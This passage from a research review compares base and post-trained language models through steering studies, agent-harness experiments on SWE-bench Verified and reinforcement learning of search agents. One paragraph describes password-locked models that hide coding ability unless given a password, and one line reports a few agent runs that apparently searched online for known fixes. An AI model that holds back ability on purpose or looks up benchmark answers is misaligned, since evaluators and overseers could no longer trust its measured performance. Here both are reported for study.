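This requires knowing which behaviours to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for patterns without being told. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a fixed list of directions:

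h ≈ b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

The dᵢ are the directions (often called *features*), each zᵢ is the strength of its direction, and b is a constant. "Sparse" means that nearly all the zᵢ are zero for any activation. This pushes each direction to capture something that recurs, and researchers name the direction by reading the text on which it is strongest. The name is an interpretation, so they also need to test the effect of adding or removing the direction.

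Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained a sparse autoencoder on sentences from a thinking model's reasoning and selected 5 to 15 categories, such as applying a known formula. They then trained one steering vector per category to make the base model's next token match the thinking model's wherever the two disagreed.

In the test, the base model writes the solution while the trained model reads along. If both predict the same next token, the base model continues unaided. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the category that is most active in the trained model, and the software adds the matching vector to the base model. Some of the results on MATH500, in percent, are:

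| Trained model | Main later training | Base | Steered base | Trained | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

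Across three maths benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 8% for the four trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The paper's figure of 11% for the second group also includes QwQ-32B. The comparison is cleanest among the 32-billion-parameter models, because they share a base model and end with similar scores.

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so it mostly teaches the model when to use steps it can already take. A model that imitates a stronger teacher may have to learn steps it lacked. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that only imitation raised the whole pass@k curve. Steering also recovered more for larger imitation-trained models, perhaps because their base models could already use more of the teacher's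 methods. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery may also mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

The 76% measures what the base model can do with the trained model's help, not on its own. The trained model decides where to intervene and which category to use, and it also provided the data for training the vectors and a small network that sets their strength. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering only 5% to 12% of tokens with a few vectors can't carry enough information to supply the answers. But one choice among 15 categories carries up to 3.9 bits, so 100 choices in a 1,000-token solution could carry 390 bits, and an answer between 0 and 999 needs only about 10. Steering is probably too crude to spell out an answer this way, but the amount of information it can carry doesn't rule it out.

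Their control experiments are more informative. In the two pairs they tested, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while choosing categories at random recovered 20% to 28%. Steering with random directions made the base model perform worse than no steering. The learned vectors clearly have a specific effect, but most of the benefit depends on using the trained model to select when to apply them. All four models trained by reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5, so the result may not extend to other model families.

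### Format features and arithmetic features

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, from September 2026, tracks how features change during training. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would have differently numbered features, so Du, Tang and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. Most of this work used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

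About ten features changed the most, and changes were largest near the network's output. The features that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. About 86% of this growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

Adding these features to the starting model had much the same effect as the training. Under a strict grader that also required a set answer format, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. When the grader ignored format, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, a change within the margin of error. The abstract's claim that steering recovers around 80% of the gain is therefore best read as applying to formatted answers.

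A separate group of features was active during arithmetic. When Du and colleagues removed these from the trained model, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparable group of formatting features made almost no difference. Adding the arithmetic features to the base model raised its accuracy by only about 6 points, whereas reinforcement learning raised it by about 34. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but became less active in the base model as it wrote.

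This is compatible with the earlier finding that a base model could solve, within 64 samples, all 29 problems "fixed" by reinforcement learning. Sampling shows that the base model sometimes keeps a correct calculation going to the end, but setting a few features to a fixed level doesn't make it do so reliably. The two results also come from different parts of the paper, and the 29-problem result is for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Venhoff and colleagues had more success with vectors that they optimised for their effect and switched on at particular moments, which suggests that timing is a large part of what training adds.

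Putting worked examples in the prompt is a simpler way to test how much ability the starting model could already use. On GSM8K, the examples raised its score from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for reinforcement learning without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4%. Prompting therefore recovered nearly all of reinforcement learning's gain on GSM8K and about a third of it on MATH-500.

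Longer training may also have improved the reasoning itself. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy ignoring format was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model. The reported percentages fit a test of 120 problems, so the difference is probably 13 problems, a modest gain that could partly be chance.

### Little new information, much better use

The dose argument moves too quickly from "training added little" to "the model could already do it". Mao and colleagues give a useful way to separate the two. A maths question with one correct answer already determines that answer, so in the notation of information theory

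H(Y | X) = 0

meaning that once the question X is known, no uncertainty remains about the answer Y. A model may still be unable to work it out. Training can make the answer accessible by changing the computation, even though it adds nothing to the information in the question.

The password-locked models are an extreme case. Given the password, a tiny amount of information, the coding model writes code as well as a good 7-billion-parameter coding model, but without it the code is at the level of Pythia-1B. The ability is certainly in the weights, because Greenblatt and colleagues put it there, but a user without the password can't use it.

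If a model can do a task after a small amount of extra training, that is therefore good evidence that earlier training supplied most of what the task requires, but weak evidence that an ordinary user could get the model to do it without the extra training. For someone judging the risk of released weights, the resources needed for the extra training matter more than which stage of training produced the ability. Almost anyone can provide one demonstration, while 1.4 million attempts at a maths problem take considerable computing power and an automatic way to check the answers.

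## Base models run as agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that a model completes in one stretch of text. Two papers from October 2026 seem to disagree about whether base models can work as agents at all.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models as coding agents, and five solved nothing. The NVIDIA-led team says this is because base models can't reliably operate a harness. Qin and colleagues format each run as a document instead of a chat, and report single-attempt scores of up to 39% on the same benchmark.

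That benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-validated tasks based on real issues in GitHub projects. The agent receives a code repository and the text of an issue, such as a bug report, and has to edit the code. An automatic grader runs tests to check whether the edit fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

The two papers conflict less than their summaries suggest, because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base is the only model that both tested on the full benchmark. It was the exception in the NVIDIA study, where it solved 20.2% of the tasks. Qin and colleagues did not test the five models that scored zero there, three from NVIDIA's Nemotron family and two from DeepSeek.

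Yu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model was simply trained on more text in the format of agent runs. The model card partly supports this. Qwen describes the model as "pre-trained only" but adds that its developers trained the chat template's special tokens so that users could fine-tune it more efficiently. The base model was therefore probably trained on chat-formatted text, but that text may not have included tool use.

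### Fitting the harness to the model

Qin and colleagues call their method ASAP, short for Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation. It changes an existing harness's document format, supplies the first three steps from an instruction-tuned model, and adds a hint for each of two common failures. The format combines Markdown headings with XML tags, much like the technical pages and shell logs in pretraining data. The harness gives one hint when the model repeats commands and the other when it submits before editing a source file. It rejects the first early submission and ends the run at the second.

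To measure the effect of the format, they ran two base models three times on each of 100 tasks. These are the percentages of runs that solved the task:

| Format of the run | Qwen3.5-35B base | MiMo-V2.5 base |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33 | 14.67 |
| Markdown | 21.67 | 30.67 |
| XML | 27.00 | 38.00 |
| Markdown and XML | 33.00 | 42.00 |

The Qwen model's score rises more than sevenfold with no change to its weights. JSON is probably so difficult because one unescaped quotation mark inside a patch can make a whole message unreadable. The mixed format's lead over plain XML is less certain, since a difference of 4 to 6 points could be partly due to chance with 300 runs per score.

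Yu and colleagues met the same problem when they asked base models to continue partly finished runs. They ended the prompt with a label announcing a tool call, but one model continued with prose in 47.9% of its outputs. In more than half of those, it made up a tool result or a user message, continuing the transcript instead of acting in it. They then added the opening characters of the command to the prompt, so that the model started generating inside the command. In a small test, this raised the share of outputs with a usable command from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the repository from 10% to 27%. Putting a line of instructions after the label instead of before it cut the share of usable commands to 12%. Prompt parity is already a problem with single questions, but when a base model runs as an agent, a poor choice of format can stop it from acting at all.

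ASAP's borrowed opening steps can give the base model information about the task as well as a format to follow, such as the layout of the repository or the contents of a relevant file. The steps come from runs by Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7. Qin and colleagues checked that they don't reveal the fix, and stopped at three steps because longer openings sometimes contained part of it. On the 100 tasks, the Qwen model scored 24.00% with no borrowed steps, 27.67% with one and 33.00% with three, a total gain of 9 points. MiMo scored 28.00%, 32.00% and 42.00%, a total gain of 14 points.

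Some of that gain may come from seeing the format in use, and some from being pointed towards the bug. A new set of openings, all written by GLM-5.3-Flash, changed no score by more than 3 points, so it doesn't seem to matter much which model writes them. This test can't separate the two effects, because the new openings were about the same tasks. Three steps from an unrelated task would demonstrate the format without pointing towards the bug.

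Even without borrowed steps, the Qwen model scored 24%, close to the 20.2% that Yu and colleagues measured for it, so some base models can operate a harness without that help. It is not known whether ASAP's format would raise the scores of the five models that scored zero.

With all three changes in place, Qin and colleagues ran six base models eight times on all 500 tasks, using adapted versions of two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands:

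| Base model | SWE-agent, pass@1 | SWE-agent, pass@8 | Tasks solved in all 8 SWE-agent runs | OpenHands, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.12 | 23.00 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.38 | 24.20 | 0 | 4.00 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 41.40 | 4 | 19.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 46.60 | 16 | 32.95 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.23 | 56.20 | 67 | 39.23 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 59.40 | 82 | 37.52 |

Qwen3-30B solves almost a quarter of the tasks at least once in eight runs but solves none of them in all eight. Model size predicts these scores poorly. Qwen3.5-9B scores higher than both GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, and the older Qwen3-30B. A likely reason is that newer base models were trained on more agent-like data, but confirming this would require developers to publish their data mixtures.

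The fixes for these issues are also public, so a model might find one online or remember it from pretraining. Qin and colleagues searched the commands in 24,000 runs and found only 17 that seemed to look for a known solution online. This largely rules out looking up the answer, but searching commands can't detect a memorised fix.

### What changes after post-training

Qin and colleagues compared two of these base models with their post-trained versions. The figures are percentages of runs, but the retrying row covers only cases where a test had failed.

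| | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
| Made a valid source edit | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
| Ran tests | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
| Edited again after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Left an empty patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |

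The base models already edit code and run tests in most runs, but they often fail to try again after a failed test and to declare the work finished. The Qwen base model solved more tasks than it submitted, so the grader must have accepted patches from runs that ended without a submission, for instance at the 30-step limit. The model would have scored much lower under a harness that counted only submitted work.

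A run can't solve its task without leaving a patch, so dividing each score by the share of runs that left one gives the success rate per patch. Post-training raised this rate from 57.7% to 75.2% for MiMo and from 44.2% to 56.8% for Qwen. If it had only made MiMo produce patches more often, MiMo's score would have risen from 37.7% to about 56.8%. Depending on which change one counts first, more frequent patches account for 19 to 25 points of MiMo's 36-point gain but only about 4 to 5.5 points of Qwen's 15-point gain, most of which came from better patches. These estimates are rough, because the tasks on which a base model produces no patch may be harder than the rest.

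The gaps reflect differences in set-up as well as post-training. The base models ran in ASAP, with borrowed steps and hints, while the post-trained models ran in the original SWE-agent, so Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. Without the borrowed steps, the base scores would probably be lower and the gaps wider. The score for the post-trained Qwen3.5-35B also depends on the test set-up. Yu and colleagues list it as 69.2%, about 20 points above the 49.4% here. The apparent effect of post-training would be 35 points using the higher score and 15 using the lower.

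For a slightly cleaner comparison, Qin and colleagues gave four of the base models the same small amount of training, fine-tuning them on 70,000 examples, and then ran them in the original SWE-agent. Qwen3.5-35B went from 34.23% to 37.47% and Qwen3.5-9B from 21.85% to 24.60%. The two weakest models gained far more, with Qwen3-30B rising from 7.38% to 19.60% and Gemma4-26B from 7.12% to 18.70%. The training may have taught those two some habits that the newer Qwen models had already learned before post-training. The effect of the training is still confounded with the change of harness, because the fine-tuned models had to start without borrowed steps. That may hide part of the benefit, particularly for the Qwen3.5 models.

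### When trajectories enter pretraining

To see where these habits come from, Qin and colleagues ran ASAP on nine checkpoints of their own 30-billion-parameter model, which was trained in five stages. By the end of the second stage, which added instruction data but no trajectories, the share of turns that the harness could parse had risen from 88.81% to 99.41%, and the share of valid tool calls from 79.78% to 97.06%. Yet the model solved only 10.15% of the repair tasks.

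The third stage introduced trajectories and extended the training window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The share of runs that produced a usable patch rose from 36.33% to 63.88%, and the share of tasks solved rose to 27.30%. The last two stages added more trajectories and longer windows, but raised the share of tasks solved only to 30.65%. In the final third of stage three, the agent score rose by 4.35 points, while scores on conventional tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning and code rose by only 0.09 points on average.

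The longer context window was introduced at the same time as the trajectories, so either or both may explain the jump. An agent run can easily exceed 8,000 tokens, so the stage-two checkpoint had to work beyond the length it had trained on, using a method that extends its window. Some of its failures may have happened because it couldn't use distant text well.

Singhal and colleagues separated the two factors in a different model. They midtrained a Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens with a 256,000-token context window, once with trajectories in the mix and once without, and then gave each version the same SFT on agent data. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 59.7% without any midtraining, 60.5% after midtraining without trajectories and 63.5% after midtraining with them. Long documents about software therefore added 0.8 points by themselves, and trajectories added another 3.0. But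 the SFT could have taught the version without trajectories much of what it lacked, so the 3.0 points estimate only the difference that remains after SFT. They aren't comparable to the 17-point jump in a base model that had no SFT.

Other developers report gains of a similar size. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), adding trajectories to the midtraining of a 72-billion-parameter model raised its score after SFT from 56.5% to 57.8%. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports gains of 7 points on an internal benchmark and 3 on another software test after adding agent trajectories and software examples without an agent loop to pretraining. Since the developers added both kinds of data, the trajectories' contribution is unknown.

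The separation between long-context use and agent skills may be partly artificial. *TrajLong* turned agent trajectories into long-document exercises, such as finding a passage, combining evidence from distant steps, or working out what a file contained after a series of edits. Midtraining on any one of these exercise types, followed by SFT, gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model higher scores on all 12 agent benchmarks than SFT alone. Trajectories are long documents in which early details matter later, so training on them can improve both long-context use and agent skills.

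### The decisive step

Instead of adapting the harness until a base model can complete a task, Yu and colleagues let a stronger agent do the work up to the moment when it writes the solution. They collected successful runs from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, then replayed them to find where the tests first passed. They call this the *decisive step*:

T* = min { T : V(P_T) = 1 }

P_T is the combined code change up to step T, and V is 1 if that change passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The search saved time by repeatedly halving the range of steps instead of testing every one. This assumes code that passes at one step keeps passing at later steps.

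At the decisive step, the recorded action is known to solve the task, and the code before it is known not to. The base model receives everything before that step and is tested in three ways.

One probe measures how likely the model finds the recorded action, in bits per byte of text:

BPB = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the action, B is the action's length in bytes, and p is the probability the model assigns each token given all the preceding text. Lower values are better. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into different tokens. The score excludes the brackets and labels of the tool-call format. On runs from SWE-Pro, another coding benchmark, the Qwen3.5-35B base model averages 0.092 and the smallest Nemotron 0.149. For a 300-byte action, these values correspond to probabilities of about one in 200 million and one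 in 29 trillion. Neither model would write exactly that text, so the probe compares the probabilities they assign to recorded actions, not their chances of solving the task. A model could also assign a low probability to the recorded fix because it assigns a higher one to another fix that works equally well.

The multiple-choice probe shows the model the recorded action beside three alternatives, which other language models wrote and the tests rejected. The model may first reason for up to 1,000 tokens. Each question appears in four arrangements, so that every action takes each of the letters A to D once, and the model's choice is the action o with the highest average probability:

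choice = argmaxₒ ¼ Σᵣ p(letter of o in arrangement r)

This cancels any general preference for a letter. On questions from SWE-bench Verified, accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 59.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The sampling probe lets the base model take over at the decisive step, for at most three steps of its own:

prefix pass@K = (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ

Here N is the number of starting points, and sᵢ is 1 if at least one of K continuations from starting point i passes the tests, whatever fix it uses. With 16 attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base solved 77.55% of the 98 SWE-bench Verified cases, although it solved none when starting from the task statement. It can evidently write many of these fixes once another agent has done the investigation. The 77.55% can't be credited to the base model as a score for the whole task, because GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 or Kimi K3 did that investigation, which is far more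 outside help than ASAP's three steps.

### Correlations over ten pairs of models

Yu and colleagues used the probes to predict which base models would become good agents. They took ten base models, paired each with a post-trained version, and asked whether the probes ranked the base models in the same order as the post-trained models' SWE-bench Verified scores. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is

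ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, when there are no ties. A value of 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed orders.

The headline correlations are 0.964 for the likelihood probe, 0.903 for multiple choice and 0.988 for sampling. HumanEval, the set of short Python problems on which Codex was tested, manages only −0.394. But the headline figures come from different sets of agent runs. The likelihood figure uses runs on a separate benchmark called DeepSWE, while the other two use runs on SWE-bench Verified itself. Putting each probe on both sets gives:

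| Probe | DeepSWE runs | SWE-bench Verified runs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Multiple choice | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Sampling, 16 attempts | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Sampling, 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.906 |

Each headline figure is therefore the better of the two columns' values. The multiple-choice correlation falls to 0.61 with runs from SWE-Pro. Sampling more attempts can also rank the models less well, because several come close to solving everything they can and their scores end up close together.

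With only ten models, small changes in rank visibly affect these correlations. Swapping one pair of neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.988, and three such swaps lower it to 0.964. A standard approximation puts the 95% range at roughly 0.85 to 0.99 for an observed 0.964, 0.63 to 0.98 for 0.903, and −0.82 to 0.31 for HumanEval's −0.394. The HumanEval result is therefore compatible with no relationship, and doesn't show that models that are better at Python make worse agents. RepoBench, a test of code completion within a repository, reached 0.830, and its range overlaps with those of the new probes.

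Even these ranges are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the ten models were independent, but three come from the Nemotron family and two from DeepSeek. They also don't correct for choosing the best of several versions of a probe. Yu and colleagues themselves give no intervals and ask readers to treat the correlations as indicative.

Ten pairs can support only a rough sorting of models that differ a great deal. The post-trained scores range from 38.8% to 80.6%, and all three probes usually rank the weak models below the strong ones. The probes are less useful for comparing models with similar scores. For example, Kimi K2 scores 2.1 points higher than Qwen3.5-35B after post-training, but the sampling probe on DeepSWE ranks it lower.

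### APTBench and its faulty questions

An older way to predict agent performance is to turn trajectories into exam questions. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) argued in *APTBench* that running base models through whole agent tasks was "not feasible", though much the same team did so a year later with ASAP. For APTBench, they cut successful runs into questions that a base model could answer after seeing a few worked examples. Given the first part of a run, the model might have to choose the best plan for the next step or write the next command word for word. In other questions, it has to locate a bug or pick the patch that fixes it. The benchmark has 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about online research.

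The questions take little compute to run, but some of them test more than they are meant to. GLM-4.5 scored 0.00 on writing the next command in a bug-fixing run, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97. It is unlikely that GLM-4.5 cannot write commands at all, since it later solved about 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in ASAP. It more likely had trouble with the format or with very long prompts. Exact matching also marks a command as wrong if it differs from the recorded one, even when it would have done the same job.

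Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions, using automated review and, where necessary, running the code. They judged 727 of them (43.2%) invalid because the marked answer was wrong or wasn't the only correct one. One question that is hard to defend had two identical options, only one of which was marked correct. The worst group was about errors during software installation, with 133 of its 147 questions judged invalid. The exact share may be open to dispute, because the auditors were promoting a rival test and relied partly on a language-model agent to design their criteria.

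Despite these faults, APTBench predicts the ranking of the ten post-trained models quite well. Its software average correlates at 0.879 with SWE-bench Verified, and even the installation questions, nine in ten of which were judged invalid, reach 0.770. One research score, which counts the words that a model's Chinese answer shares with the reference answer, reaches 0.988. That equals the best result from the decisive-step probes, although this word overlap has little to do with repairing code. Models from better-resourced developers tend to be better at many things, and any test that picks up this general difference can rank ten models well. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a test measures the particular skill in its name. The evidence is stronger for the decisive-step probes, regardless of their correlation, because actual tests confirm their answers.

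### Predicting a ranking and dividing credit

Even if base models' agent scores perfectly predicted their ranking after post-training, they wouldn't show how much of each final score comes from pretraining. Suppose three base models score 0%, 5% and 10% as agents, and post-training adds 60 points to each. Their order stays the same, but post-training supplied most of every final score. Pretraining explains the differences between the models in this example, but that inference is safe only if all three received the same post-training.

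The developers of the ten models in the NVIDIA study each used their own training recipe, and a developer with good agent data may well have put it into both pretraining and post-training. To check for this, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical SFT on 16.8 billion tokens. The smallest Nemotron then scored 28.5%, a larger one 53.1% and Qwen3.5-35B 61.2%, the same order as their published post-trained versions. All three probes ranked the models in that order when using SWE-Pro runs, but two of them swapped a pair when using DeepSWE runs. A random ordering of three models would be right one time in six, so this is only mild support for the probes. The experiment does show that large differences between base models can survive identical later training.

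Choosing between two data mixtures for the same model is harder, because the candidates may end up only 2 or 3 points apart. Singhal and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the decisive-step study, tried using the likelihood probe for this. It agreed with post-training results better than the other likelihood scores they had tried, but not closely enough to guide recipe decisions. So they went back to giving every candidate the same SFT and running the finished agents.

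## Reinforcement learning inside the action loop

Reinforcement learning inside the action loop trains an agent on its own actions, whereas fine-tuning on recorded runs trains it on another system's. As with maths problems, reinforcement learning could let the agent solve tasks that its starting model never solves, or only make it succeed more often at tasks the starting model sometimes solves. Repeated sampling alone is a weaker test of this for agents than for maths problems, because an agent needs enough steps within each attempt as well as enough attempts.

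### Attempts and steps

Suppose an agent has to find the nationality of an obscure film's director, using a tool that returns one page per search. The first search finds the director's name and the second looks up that person. An agent that may search only once has to guess the name. If it guesses correctly once in 10,000 tries, 64 attempts give it only a 0.6% chance of success, because it can't carry results from one attempt to the next. If it could search twice in the same attempt, it wouldn't need to guess.

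*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model without tools can reproduce a run containing a tool's output only by guessing that output token by token. An improvement that comes from tool access can therefore be mistaken for a gain from training. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared text-only and code-running versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before and after reinforcement learning, and found that running code raised pass@k. A fair test of training gives the untrained and trained models the same tools and number of steps.

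Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure for such tests. Pass@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T interactions with the environment:

pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts made with limit T, and c_T is the number that succeed. Raising k gives the agent more separate attempts, while raising T gives it more chances within each attempt to act on what it has found. With T = 0, the measure is ordinary pass@k without tools.

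In theory, raising the step limit T can't lower the score, because an agent can ignore the extra steps. In practice, changing the limit may change how the agent behaves. On one group of questions, Zhai and colleagues' starting model scored 31.6% in a single attempt when allowed up to two searches but 18.6% when allowed up to five, perhaps because it kept searching when it could have answered.

### Two hundred training questions

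Zhai and colleagues tested three kinds of task, with 100 problems each. Maths problems without tools served as a control. The other two came from HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. Comparison questions name both things to look up, so the two searches are independent. In bridge questions, like the one about the film director, the second search depends on the result of the first. Each search returned the best match from the question's ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant.

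The "base" model in this study was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. The study can therefore separate agent training from instruction tuning, but it can't show what pretraining contributed.

Zhai and colleagues trained two new versions of it on the same 200 questions, half of them comparison and half bridge. For SFT, the model imitated one scripted run per question. For reinforcement learning, it made its own runs of up to five searches, and GRPO rewarded answers that matched the correct one. Each model then made 64 attempts at every test problem. These are the numbers of problems solved at least once, with up to five searches on the HotPotQA questions:

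| Task | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by SFT | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 5 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 2 | 5 and 1 |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 3 and 7 | 5 and 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what the agent can do, specifically on tasks with dependent searches. Part of their evidence is how scores change with the number of attempts. On bridge questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored below the starting model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but above it with 64 (81% against 77%). Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern in maths. On comparison questions, the trained model's lead shrank from 17 points with four attempts to 4 points with 64, so there the training mostly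 made the model succeed more often on questions the starting model could already sometimes answer.

### What five gains and one loss can prove

An exact sign test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if gains and losses were equally likely. For 5 gains and 1 loss, it is

p = 2 × [C(6,0) + C(6,1)] / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

Chance would produce a result like this more than one time in five, so it is weak evidence of expansion. The split was also 5 to 1 on independent searches, so these counts are no reason to think dependent searches are special. Pooling the two groups gives 10 gains and 2 losses, with p = 0.04. This is modest evidence that training helped on search questions in general, though choosing to pool after seeing the results makes it look stronger than it is. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much clearer split for a 27-billion-parameter model trained to write formal program specifications.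 Within 256 attempts, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and 1 only before.

Zhai and colleagues defend their result by resampling the attempts, which gave 95% ranges of 2 to 8 for gains and 1 to 5 for losses on bridge questions. They emphasise that both ranges stay above zero, but a count can't be negative, and the two ranges overlap. The result also comes from a single training run. Its checkpoint at step 850 of 1,000 solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model.

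They also describe the newly solved questions as beyond the starting model "at any sampling budget". But 64 failures in a row are compatible with a per-attempt success rate as high as 4.6%.

The bridge questions depend less on a second search than their name suggests. With one search per attempt, the starting model solved 67 of the 100 at least once in 64 attempts, and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 71. There are only ten paragraphs to search, so a lucky query can find the second relevant paragraph directly, and the model may be able to supply some of the facts without searching. More attempts can often replace the second search in this test, although they couldn't in the film example.

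### Scripted examples and the agent's own runs

The evidence for a difference between the two trained models is stronger. The reinforcement learning model solved 9 bridge questions that the SFT model missed, and missed 1 that the SFT model solved (p = 0.02). The evidence that SFT made the starting model worse is weaker, with 3 questions gained and 7 lost (p = 0.34).

Zhai and colleagues attribute the 9-to-1 difference to the learning signal, because both models trained on the same 200 questions. But the amount and variety of practice also differed. SFT used 200 scripted runs and took about 12 minutes, while reinforcement learning used 16,000 of the agent's own runs and took about 55 hours. Every scripted run made two searches, using the exact titles of the relevant paragraphs, which an agent can't know in advance.

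Imitating these scripts made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the SFT model produced an average of 14.7 different search sequences, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 45.5 after reinforcement learning. The narrow scripts may therefore explain much of SFT's poor result.

*KARL* (2026) made a better-matched comparison with GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model that searches collections of documents. For SFT, the model imitated runs from two specialist agents already trained by reinforcement learning, which improved its overall performance. Combining several parallel attempts then raised its score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the kinds of task it had trained on, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on others. A version trained directly by reinforcement learning benefited from parallel attempts on both kinds of task. Good demonstrations can therefore teach an agent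 a lot, but here the skills carried over less well to new kinds of task.

### When the agent has fewer turns

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence of gains. The researchers trained mainly Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using three reinforcement learning algorithms. In the five environments, agents had to find a route across a grid (FrozenLake), revise programs after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), call tools (BFCL), query databases (InterCode-SQL) and complete command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench).

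They too use "base" for the starting checkpoint. Qwen's pretrained checkpoints normally have names ending in "Base", so two of their starting models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, are probably the post-trained releases. Another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had certainly been post-trained.

The trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts rose to 128. That is better evidence that training expanded what they can do than a gain with one attempt, but they could still fall behind with more attempts. In Yang's maths experiments, the models trained with GRPO fell behind their starting model only near 200 attempts.

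The number of turns mattered more. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts, before and after GRPO:

| Environment | Full turn limit | Before, quarter of turns | After, quarter of turns | Before, all turns | After, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
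| BFCL | 24 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

The trained model leads in every environment when it has all its turns, but trails in all of them when it has only a quarter. On DeepCoder-MT, its 9.7-point lead becomes an 11.3-point deficit. Those programming tasks can still be solved within the shorter limit, because each needs only one correct submission.

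Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B and its trained version the same partly finished runs and scored their next actions. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT cases and 42.8% of FrozenLake cases, but those shares rose to 67.3% and 65.7% after a deliberately introduced error. When each model continued from such an error to the end, the trained model succeeded in 38.5% of programming runs and 51.3% of FrozenLake runs, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for Qwen3-4B.

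Training therefore seems to have improved recovery from mistakes more than it improved ordinary steps. The programming result needs some caution, because each step is scored by the share of tests the submitted program passes. A rough draft submitted to get useful error messages scores badly, even if submitting it is sensible for an agent with nine turns left.

The weakness with few turns comes largely from training with a fixed, generous limit. Zhu and colleagues instead varied the limit during training and told the model how many turns remained. With a quarter of the full turn limit, Qwen3-8B then scored 45.5% on DeepCoder-MT, compared with 31.5% after fixed-limit training and 42.8% before reinforcement learning. Its score with the full limit barely changed, at 66.8%. Evaluators who compare models under only one turn limit can therefore attribute a gain or loss to reinforcement learning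 when it comes from the limit used in training.

### Larger models and longer searches

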